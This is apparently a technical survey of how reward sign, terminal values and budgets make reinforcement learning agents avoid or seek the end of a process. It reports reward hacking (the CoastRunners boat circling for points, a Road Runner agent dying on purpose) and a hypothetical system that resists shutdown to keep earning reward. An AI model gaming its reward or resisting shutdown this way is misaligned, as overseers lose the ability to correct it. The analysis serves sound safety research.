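where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $b$ is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed $b$ above zero, however small, the policy that maximises $\hat r$ in their example gets the worst possible true reward, provided that $M$ is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave.

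Designers can make this mistake by hand, but it can also come from learning a reward function from human choices. People often prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, but the usual learning method assumes that they choose only according to the rewards they have already seen. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where people compare single steps from the same starting point and take the future into account. With unlimited data, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, if the common state has a 1% chance of ending at each step, this learned reward function produces the worst policy for any $M$ above about 1.01.

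A task is vulnerable when states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in states with high value but low reward. Harvesting an orchard could be such a task. Ripe fruit on a branch is valuable because someone can pick it, and the tree is bare for a long time after the harvest. If gardeners prefer the sight of a tree full of ripe fruit, an agent that learns its reward from their choices may never pick any.

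Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their small example, but they find a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

This has the same structure as the choice between picking and stripping the tree. If staying on the ladder gives a reward of $s$ per step and finishing gives $M$ once, a discounting agent should finish only if $M$ exceeds $s/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $M$ would have to be more than 100 times $s$. The agent has a reason to keep the process going, but only because this lets it keep collecting a mistaken reward.

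In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It may never cure the patient, because the reward stops once the patient no longer needs therapy. In another, a person wants a system to shut down, but its learned reward function may give credit for each step towards shutdown, so the system earns more by staying on and repeating those steps. This incentive comes from rewarding progress towards shutdown, whereas the more familiar argument about shutdown is that a system needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal.

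## How the sign of the reward turns avoidance of the end into pursuit of it

In the orchard, a living tree has given the agent a positive reward at every step and a dead tree has given none, so the agent never gained from the tree's death itself. Suppose instead that the effort of tending the tree outweighs the value of the fruit, and the reward at each step is −1. At a hazard of 5% and $\gamma = 0.99$, a living tree is then worth −16.8 and a dead one 0. Because $V - W$ is now negative, the inequality for protection works in reverse, and the agent would accept a further loss of up to 0.67 per step to raise the hazard from 5% to 9%.

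### The same constant on every reward

Designers often choose the zero point of a reward function for convenience, which is harmless in a task that never ends. If the process ends at a time $T$ that depends on the policy, though, adding a constant $k$ to every reward changes the return from $J_0(\pi)$ to

$$J_k(\pi) = J_0(\pi) + k\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The factor after $k$ is the policy's expected discounted lifetime, so a positive $k$ favours policies that live long and a negative $k$ favours policies that end early. Milosevic and colleagues used the first effect to achieve survival with a constant. In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) state that subtracting a large enough constant from the reward makes it optimal to end the episode as quickly as possible, while adding one encourages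 the agent to prolong it.

For a tree with a hazard of 5% that pays 5 when stripped, the two policies are worth

$$\text{pick: } 16.8 + 16.8\,k \qquad\qquad \text{strip: } 5 + k$$

With $k = 0$ the agent picks. The two actions have equal returns at about $k = -0.75$, and below that the agent strips the tree on the first day. Each picking gives a reward of 0.25 at that point, so an agent can prefer the end even when all its rewards are positive, provided that ending gives something extra. At $k = -6$ both actions have negative returns, and stripping is better because its return is $-1$ instead of $-84$.

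Adding a constant $k$ to the rewards can change how policies rank, because every state receives it except the dead tree. If the dead tree also gave a reward of $k$ at each step forever, every policy would gain the same $k/(1-\gamma)$ and the ranking would not change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, because the dead tree's reward of zero stays zero.

### An idealised agent that can die

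Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the corresponding results for AIXI, a mathematical model of a very general agent that can learn any computable environment, although no computer could run it exactly. AIXI weighs all the programs that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent estimates a 3% chance that it will receive no next observation and so take no next action.

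This kind of death is provably equivalent to moving, with the missing probability, to an absorbing state where the reward is zero, like the end of an ordinary episode. An agent that has never explicitly represented death therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of exactly zero.

The next two results concern an agent that knows its true environment:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. The proof assumes that some other action has a value different from zero, which must then be positive.
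- If rewards are always negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available, since every alternative has a negative value.

Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues remark that the reward range in a sense sets how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself.

Both results are about certain death, and neither settles what an agent does when death is only a risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of such a risk. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the process with no reward. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards makes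 playing safe worth 0.4 and taking the risk worth about 0.47. The agent then prefers to risk death, even though both rewards are still positive.

The example also depends on when the agent receives the reward. In the orchard, the agent receives the reward for a step even if the tree dies during it. If the agent in this example also received the reward for its final step, taking the risk would be worth 4/3 from the start, and no subtraction would be needed.

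### What survivors come to believe

AIXI does not know its environment and has to estimate the danger from experience. Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses: the true, risky environment, and a safe one that is identical except that the missing probability is divided among the possible observations. They prove that the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one never rise, because only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky one, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

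Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a 1% hazard per step and to no hazard at all. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the hazard by 0.99. Its belief in the hazard falls to 27% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500, even though the true hazard has not changed. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death along the course it actually follows goes to zero. An agent that keeps facing a 1% hazard is certain to die before reaching that limit, so the steady decline in its estimate matters more than the limit itself.

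This confidence does not extend to actions the agent has never tried. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". They describe an agent that can either walk on safely or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, and it goes on believing that it might be.

False confidence weakens the incentive to protect something. An agent that estimates the hazard at a quarter of its true size will see less to gain from reducing it, and may give up protection that is worthwhile. The orchard's agent can correct such an error after losing a few trees. An agent whose own end is at stake can't learn from that end unless something outside it keeps a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm does this by starting a new episode after each ending and learning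 from the one before.

### A tripwire made of negative rewards

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sign reversal could serve as a tripwire, a safety mechanism that shuts a system down if it crosses some line, such as reaching a dangerous level of ability. Somebody usually has to specify that line, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way round it. An agent with negative rewards would need no specified line, because it would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve itself.

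They note that an agent that seeks its own destruction is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Their theorems do not help with either problem, because an agent that gets zero from every kind of death has no reason to prefer a harmless one. There is also no reason to expect the agent to become able to end the process at the level of intelligence that worries the designer. If a simple action ends it, the device will remove useful agents long before dangerous ones. If ending it is hard, the agent has a motive to become more capable first.

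Wyeth and Hutter argue that the missing probability can represent the agent's ignorance just as naturally as its chance of death. If it represents ignorance, a program that stops producing output has run out of predictions, and the agent doesn't know what comes next. They know of no strong argument that these gaps in prediction tend to coincide with a real chance of death.

Values under ignorance can be calculated with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities are incomplete. Here it amounts to assuming the worst about whatever the agent cannot predict. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst is zero forever, which is the same as death, so the calculation gives AIXI's standard value. If they lie between −1 and 0, the worst is −1 forever, and the agent avoids what it cannot predict instead of seeking it. Adding a constant to all rewards then shifts every total equally,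 so it no longer turns avoidance into pursuit. The self-destructive behavior of Martin and colleagues' agent depends on fixing the value of the unknown at zero.

### A grid with a good exit and a bad one

An example from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows the range of behaviour between the two extremes. The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The top right corner is an exit with reward +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with reward −1. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. There is no discounting, and every step before the exit gives the same reward $r$.

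Solving the Bellman equation for different values of $r$ gives the following policies. Between the ranges shown, the policy changes one square at a time.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.65 | Make for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.45 to −0.09 | Take a shortest route to the good exit, even if it passes the bad one |
| −0.04 | From the bottom row, go the long way round to avoid the bad exit |
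| −0.02 to 0 | Take no risk at all of slipping into the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) sorts the same kind of policies by how unpleasant life in the grid is. The first row is the clearest case of an agent that seeks the end. From the square to the left of the bad exit, moving right earns a total of $r - 1$, while moving up and then right earns $2r + 1$. Without slips, the agent should take the bad exit if $r$ is below −2. Slips make the longer route even longer, which raises the threshold to −1.65.

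The square below the bad exit gives the rule in its simplest form. The agent can go up into the exit or left, back along the bottom row. Writing $C$ for the value of the square on the left and $D$ for the value of the agent's own square, the two moves are worth

$$\text{up: } r + 0.8(-1) + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,D \qquad\quad \text{left: } r + 0.8\,C + 0.1(-1) + 0.1\,D$$

Carrying on and heading for the bad exit are equally good exactly when the value of carrying on, $C$, is $-1$. The agent deliberately walks into the bad exit when $C$ is below $-1$, which happens when $r$ is below $-0.45$.

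In the fourth row, the penalty for each step is so small that an agent beside the bad exit pushes against the wall on the other side until a slip carries it up or down. In the last row, it avoids the good exit in the same way, because leaving would stop rewards that could otherwise continue forever. In an exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 06*, students find the best policy for a grid with exits worth +1 and −1, first with a reward of +2 in every other square and then with −2. In Russell and Norvig's grid, +2 would produce the policy in the last row and −2 the policy in the first.

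With discounting, staying forever is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the reward per step, so the agent should stay only if $r$ is more than $1-\gamma$ times the exit's reward, rather than more than zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent next to the good exit should still leave if the reward per step is 0.005, but should stay if it is 0.02.

### A boat that would not finish and a bird that died on purpose

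Agents have learned both kinds of behaviour in video games. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat race that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

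Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain this as badly designed shaping, meaning extra rewards meant to guide an agent towards its real goal. In OpenAI's own, slightly different account, the targets were part of the game's score, which the researchers used as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of winning the race. The difference affects what could have fixed the problem, because a designer can correct a shaping reward so that it leaves the best policy for the real goal unchanged, but here the reward did not contain the real goal at all.

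In the second case, the agent seeks death even though every reward is positive. In Road Runner, a bird collects seed for points while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that agents find a "score exploit": they let the bird die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent can keep earning reward after the bird loses a life, and it earns more by going back, so $W$ is greater than $V$ in the inequality. The sign of $V - W$ determines whether an agent avoids an event, and the sign of the rewards is enough to settle this only when no reward can follow the event.

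The researchers call the exploit a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in, so an agent that played Level 2 better would have no motive to use it. They were testing a "blocker", a network trained on human decisions to stop catastrophic actions, and they counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. They worried that an agent exploring at random could find deaths unlike those in the blocker's training examples, and so learn a new version of the exploit.

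### Trainers who praise too much

The reward can also come from people who watch the agent and press a button to approve or disapprove. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that such people mostly approve. They looked at 46 trainers from two earlier studies, 27 who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive a car out of a valley. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. This held even for eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

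Positive rewards are a problem if the task ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can then earn more by repeating a loop of rewarded actions than by finishing, like the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits, and at $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward for finishing can overcome it.

To test this, they had an agent maximise each of the reward models learned from the 19 car trainers, at a range of discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more approval as they got worse at the task. However, these trainers had been teaching an agent that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that also took future reward into account.

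Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained a simulated robot, with one of five discount factors, to find water in a grid. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers adapted, and most of those whose agents had a discount factor of 0.99 or above gave more punishment than reward. But 35 of the 42 learned reward functions still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

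A short-sighted agent avoids the trap, but it doesn't plan at all. Making every reward negative would also work if every ending were a success. Knox and Stone reject this solution because the designer would need to know in advance that no ending is a failure. If some endings are failures, an agent with only negative rewards might hurry towards a failure, like the agent in the first row of the gridworld table.

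When the task was instead made continuous, reaching the water took the robot back to the start with more reward to come. Agents with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ then had the highest rate of full success. They also seemed to have learned the goal and not just a route. Of the 19 successfully trained agents in this group, 18 reached the water from all ten squares tested off the usual path, and 9 found a way round a new obstacle. Only two agents from all the other groups combined found a way round it.

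This success depended on an algorithm that updated the value of every square in the grid many times per step. Larger tasks would require a method that mostly updates squares near the robot. With such a method, the robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, instead of 93. An agent can get stuck in a nearby loop of small rewards when it has not yet learned what lies beyond it.

### Putting a price on the end

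In Knox and Stone's continuous task, the end has the same value as starting again. A designer can also set the value of the end directly. The usual choice is zero, which is neutral only when every other step also gives zero reward.

De Asis and colleagues set a price on the end to make reward shifts harmless. They want to subtract the average reward $b$ from every reward, because values centred near zero are often easier to learn. Since ending is equivalent to staying in an absorbing state forever, they subtract $b$ there forever as well, which gives the terminal state a value of

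$$-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

In the orchard, subtracting 0.75 from each reward made the agent indifferent between picking and stripping. If a dead tree is also worth −75, picking is worth −58.2 and stripping −70, which restores the original gap of 11.8.

The formula fails at $\gamma = 1$, where it divides by zero. For that case, De Asis and colleagues give a second version that subtracts $b$ only once, at the end, so every policy that eventually finishes loses the same amount. In their tests, centring made an agent learn considerably faster in a 10 by 10 grid where each step gave a reward of $-1$, but it made little difference where the only reward was 1 for finishing. It improved learning in four of five small arcade games.

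This method preserves whatever preference the original rewards expressed. It can't tell the designer what the end should be worth in the first place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, show how much can depend on that choice. Active inference is a theory in which an agent acts to minimise a cost called expected free energy. The cost is high when the agent expects to land in states it does not prefer, or to make observations that tell it little. Their agent lives on a 5 by 5 grid with food in two opposite corners, uses one unit of energy per step and dies at zero. They compared three prices for dying:

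| Price of dying | Behaviour of the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rates being nearly dead above being well fed |
| 100 | Stays alive and explores |
| 1,382 | Lives much longer but keeps to a small part of the grid |

Because the agent minimises a cost, giving death a cost of zero has the same effect as a zero-reward end in a world of negative rewards. Only the highest cost of death, 1,382, is consistent with the rest of the model. The agent's stated preference for the dead state is one in a million, which corresponds to a cost of 13.8 per step, and incurring that cost forever at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a discounted total of 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote nevertheless used 100 throughout, because it gave the most balanced behaviour. This implies a preference for death of 0.37, where 1 would mean that death was as good as any other state.

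The price mattered mainly for agents that chose their actions with some randomness. Agents that almost always took the lowest-cost action behaved nearly the same under all three prices. A price that works well for an agent with one setting may therefore be wrong for it with another.

### Shaping rewards that cancel

The standard way to add guidance without changing the best policy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless run these additions cancel except for the first. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what is left if the run stops after $N$ steps in state $s_N$. The return changes from $U$ to

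$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every policy because they all start in $s_0$. The middle term depends on where and when the agent stops, so it can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two exits, where the first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent chooses the wrong exit whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting $\Phi(s_N)$ to zero wherever a run stops solves this, because the last shaping reward then cancels all the potential the agent has built up on the way. Dropping the last shaping reward instead would not work, because the states just before the exits can have different potentials too. The shift used by De Asis and colleagues is the special case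 of zero terminal potential in which every other state has the potential $b/(1-\gamma)$.

Grześ also applies the rule of setting the final potential to zero to runs cut off by a time limit, while a state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it. This is correct if the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. If the learner bootstraps there, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the limit is only a training device, the potential should stay. The shaped value of the last state is its true value minus $\Phi(s_N)$, which already cancels the potential added by the last shaping reward. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

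Shaping of this kind preserves the original objective, including its faults. It could not have made the boat in CoastRunners finish the race, because circling was already the best policy for the score.

### Penalties that shrink when a limit is broken

Gated rewards raise the problem of sign in a different place. Constraints as Terminations multiplies each step's reward by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ grows with the size of a violation, and it assumes that rewards are never negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* explains what goes wrong otherwise. Engineers usually discourage wasteful or jerky movement with penalties, so that the reward is a task term $r^+$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times some quantity $\psi$, such as the power used. The gate then gives

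$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda\,(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

and a violation reduces the penalty by the same factor as the reward.

Suppose a step has a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, for a total of −2. If the robot breaks a soft limit with $\delta = 0.25$, the total rises to −1.5. If it breaks a hard limit, with $\delta = 1$, the total rises to zero and the robot also avoids all later penalties. A robot that exceeds its torque limit is usually drawing a lot of power, so it gets the discount when the penalty is largest.

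The researchers fix this by making every term a reward for good behaviour. They replace $-\lambda\psi$ with a term proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. This term is largest when $\psi$ is zero and is never negative, so breaking a limit can only reduce the return. They use such terms for power, smoothness and stability. In simulated lunar gravity, their four-legged robot placed its gripper within 3.2 cm of the target on average without breaking any hard limit. Their comparison policies differed in which constraints applied, so the experiments do not show how much of this result came from the change of sign.

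The new form has drawbacks of its own. Unlike a penalty that keeps growing with $\psi$, the exponential flattens out. Once power use is five times $\mu$, doubling it lowers the term by less than 0.01, so the robot has little incentive to avoid the increase. The new form also rewards the robot for every step on which it stays within its limits, even if it does nothing else. This is mostly harmless for a robot that has to hold a pose. In a task that ends on completion, however, finishing would stop those rewards, so a robot that stood still could collect more reward than one that completed the task.

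## Budgets that end the process when they run out

In the orchard, the agent's reward was fruit, and the health of the tree kept the process going. For a trader, money is both the reward and what keeps the process going. Profits add to the capital available for trading, losses reduce it, and trading stops when none is left. Each reward therefore counts toward the total and also affects how long the process lasts.

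### Survival bandits

The simplest version of this problem is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, and each arm pays random rewards from an unknown but fixed distribution. In *Open Problem*, Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) gave the agent a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and called this a survival bandit. The game ends in ruin if the budget runs out. They left open how to measure success when the agent wants both high rewards and a low risk of ruin, and what the best strategy would be.

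Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, studied arms that pay either +1 or −1. If an agent with budget $B$ always pulls an arm that wins with probability $p$ above 1/2, its chance of never being ruined is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{B}$$

At $p = 0.55$, the chance of never running out is 18% with a budget of 1, 87% with a budget of 10 and 98% with a budget of 20. If $p$ is 1/2 or less, an agent that keeps playing the arm will eventually run out.

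The next simulation had ten arms with $p$ between 0.45 and 0.55, a starting budget of 10 and 5,000 rounds. An agent that always pulled the best arm survived in 86% of runs. UCB1, a standard method that explores heavily in the early rounds, survived in 25%. Thompson sampling, which is close to optimal when the budget can't run out, survived in 36%, and a crude method that usually picks the arm with the best record and sometimes a random one survived in 37%. With 2,000 runs for each method, chance could explain the one-point gap between the last two, but Thompson sampling had clearly lost its usual advantage.

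Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, proved that no strategy is best for every set of arms. They constructed a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any strategy that beats it on some sets of arms does worse on others. They generally advise surviving first and maximising reward later, which may require different arms at each stage. Suppose arm A gives +1 with probability 10% and −1 with probability 1%, arm B gives +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 30%, and both give 0 otherwise. B has the higher average reward, 0.3 per pull against 0.09. But with a budget of 1, always pulling B leads to ruin half the time, compared with 10% for A. With a budget of 5, B's risk falls to 3%. Since no round can reduce the budget by more than 1, an agent whose budget exceeds the number of rounds left can ignore the risk of ruin.

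### Losing only what is there

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, start from the same model but assume that the agent already knows the odds. They also allow a single loss to be larger than the whole budget. After an outcome with reward $R$, the budget becomes

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R)$$

and the process stops if it reaches zero. The agent never has to cover a loss beyond its budget, so the reward it maximises is the clipped reward

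$$\tilde R = \max(-b,\, R)$$

This is limited liability, as in a company whose shareholders can lose their investment but don't owe the company's debts. With no discounting, the value of having budget $b$ at time $t$ splits into two terms:

$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde R\bigr] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

Clipping raises the expected reward of a gamble, because it shrinks the worst losses without changing the gains. But the agent can earn later rewards only while it has some budget left, which gives it a reason to be cautious. Over a whole run, the clipped rewards add up to the final budget minus the initial one, so the agent is maximising its expected final budget, which cannot fall below zero.

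### An assistant and an impatient user

In the main example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the budget is a user's patience. An AI assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, deeply detailed one. A satisfied user adds 10 to a running total, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total reaches zero, the user ends the conversation.

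| Action | Outcomes | Expected reward | Expected clipped reward at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses exactly 10 in either bad outcome. The moderate answer then has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$, and the extreme answer has one of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$. If one round is left, the assistant gives the extreme answer, although that answer's true expected reward is lower.

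In the last round this is the best choice at any budget below 50. Above 50, the moderate answer is better because the assistant has enough to lose. Its expected further reward falls as its budget grows, from 9 at a budget of 10 to 7 at 50. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that in the last round a larger budget never raises the expected further reward, because it only exposes the agent to more of each loss.

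The example doesn't separate gambling from caution as cleanly as it could. At a budget of 20 or less, a bad outcome from either answer ends the conversation, and the extreme answer is half as likely as the moderate one to have a bad outcome. The extreme answer is therefore better for survival as well as for clipped reward. The cautious alternative is to keep asking questions rather than give the moderate answer.

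Eleven questions raise the assistant's budget from 10 to 21, where one dissatisfied user no longer ends the conversation. Each question earns about 6 less reward than a moderate answer, so all eleven give up about 66. One extreme answer raises the budget most of the way at once, but it carries a 5% risk of losing all future reward, which is about 7 per round. That risk lowers expected reward by about 35 with 100 rounds left and by about 70 with 200. This fits the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant stops giving the extreme answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

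### How budget and time change the choice

The general results cover three kinds of choice. An agent is risk-neutral if it picks the action with the highest expected reward before clipping. It follows survival preferences if it picks the action most likely to keep it going. It is risk-seeking if it picks the action with the best upside, counting only the outcomes that don't reduce the budget. One action can fit more than one description.

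A lemma shows that an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, and that the budget needed for this shrinks as the deadline approaches. The proof uses a budget big enough to cover the worst loss in every remaining round. For the assistant, that would be 100 per round, although 50 is enough in the last round.

**Small budgets and long horizons.** Two theorems give conditions for caution. In one, the agent picks the action most likely to survive the next step if its advantage in survival probability is at least

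$$\frac{\varepsilon + \bar v - \underline v}{\bar v}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the immediate reward it gives up, and $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ are the highest and lowest future values over all budgets. This is close to the earlier test for protecting a condition, with an allowance for the fact that a risky action may leave the agent richer. As the horizon grows, $\bar v$ usually grows faster than the gap $\bar v - \underline v$, so even a small advantage in survival is eventually enough. The condition is stricter than necessary. For the assistant it holds only with more than 400 rounds left, well after the computed policy has turned cautious. The other theorem gives a similar condition for choosing the action most likely to survive to the end.

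**Small budgets near the deadline.** The last theorem shows that the agent becomes risk-seeking when it has little to lose and little future left. At that point it gives up little reward if the process ends, though it doesn't gain from the ending the way an agent with uniformly negative rewards does.

At low budgets and short horizons, the agent's expected return is higher than the return from always taking the risk-neutral action with no risk of ruin, because someone else absorbs part of its losses. If the horizon is long and the budget is still low, the agent's return is lower than that baseline because it spends many rounds on safe actions with low rewards. The difference disappears at high budgets. A randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20 gave the same pattern.

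### A principal who pays the rest

The assistant's principal, the person it works for, may have to bear the losses that clipping leaves out of the assistant's calculation. With one round left and a budget of 10, the principal expects 7 from a moderate answer and 4.5 from an extreme one. With clipping, the assistant expects 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the extreme one, so it picks the extreme answer, which is worse for the principal.

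A larger penalty for the very dissatisfied user would not solve this problem, because the agent cannot lose more than its budget. With a budget of 10, it loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or a million.

The principal can make a different action more attractive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that suitable bonuses can rule out a harmful outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that risks it. Asking for detail always leaves the user neutral and an extreme answer never does, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make the assistant ask for detail instead of giving an extreme answer.

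With this fix, the principal gets a question worth only 1 instead of an extreme answer worth 4.5. In the last round, the principal gains from the bonus only if a very dissatisfied user really means a loss of more than 170, for instance because of harm that continues after the conversation. The principal would rather have the moderate answer, but a bonus for satisfied users gives the assistant even more reason to choose the extreme one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that if the assistant couldn't ask questions, the principal could not rule out the harmful outcome at low budgets. A positive reward for dissatisfied users would rule it out in the last round, since only the moderate answer produces them, but few principals would want to train an assistant that way.

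Penalties fail here because the final loss is clipped, and ending the process would not be enough by itself. In the orchard, the agent received its last reward in full. If the assistant's final reward could be −100 whatever its budget, the extreme answer would be worth 4.5 to it as well, and it would choose the moderate one. The termination penalties used by Sun and colleagues work this way. A designer who controls the recorded reward can therefore remove the conflict by recording the whole loss, but this isn't possible when the reward is the balance of an account that cannot go below zero.

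A principal and an agent can also disagree because the agent plans over too short a period. A longer horizon gives the agent more future reward to protect and can lead it to reject the gamble. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the agent's present value divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. Planning further ahead takes more computation, and the horizon can also be too long. An assistant that plans for 200 rounds will spend the first few on questions, which is a poor use of a conversation that lasts only five.

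### Two coins and five language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a small version of the problem. The player has a budget of \$1 and a fixed number of rounds. A silver coin always pays \$1, while a golden coin wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

The golden coin has an average gain of zero, so the agent would have no reason to choose it without limited liability. With limited liability, the expected final budgets if the agent plays optimally afterwards are as follows.

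| Rounds | Golden coin first | Silver coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$5.50 | \$2.00 |
| 3 | \$6.88 | \$6.50 |
| 5 | \$7.72 | \$7.63 |
| 8 | \$9.00 | \$9.00 |
| 10 | \$10.00 | \$11.00 |

Gold is better with one, three or five rounds and ties with silver at two, four, six, seven or eight. From nine rounds on, silver is better.

The researchers asked three reasoning models and two models without extended reasoning which coin they would pick first. They also repeated the three-round game with an instruction to answer fast and not spend time thinking.

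| Models | 3 rounds, unlimited thinking | 3 rounds, fast answer | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gold | silver | silver |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | silver | not tested | silver |

They take this as a sign that models discover limited liability when they can reason for long enough, but they present it as an illustration, not a statistical result. The strongest evidence comes from the three-round game. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards from the last round and got 6.875 for gold and 6.5 for silver, and o3 gave the same figures.

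The other answers are weaker evidence for the reading. The prompt does not say who pays the remaining \$9 when a player with \$1 loses \$10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it would have −\$9 after a loss and still chose gold. If that debt counted, gold would be worth about \$2 and silver \$4. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro charged itself the full \$10 for a loss and calculated that silver was ahead by 5.5, but the true margin is 1. Silver was the right choice, but a player who overlooked limited liability would also have chosen it.

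In a related poker test of six newer models, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 and left the other five players' chips unchanged. Most of the models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering but raised less often when it had 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The researchers conclude that there is no uniform "last-stand" response. This is what the theory predicts for small budgets and long horizons, but it doesn't test whether models gamble near a deadline, because they weren't told how many hands were left.

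### When the agent does not know the odds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their model is heavily simplified. It has a single resource in discrete amounts, and the agent knows every probability and reward and plans perfectly. They do not study how an agent would learn in such a problem. They also warn that reward changes meant to prevent gambling could have side effects, and that a budget threshold may not capture every way a deployed system can fail.

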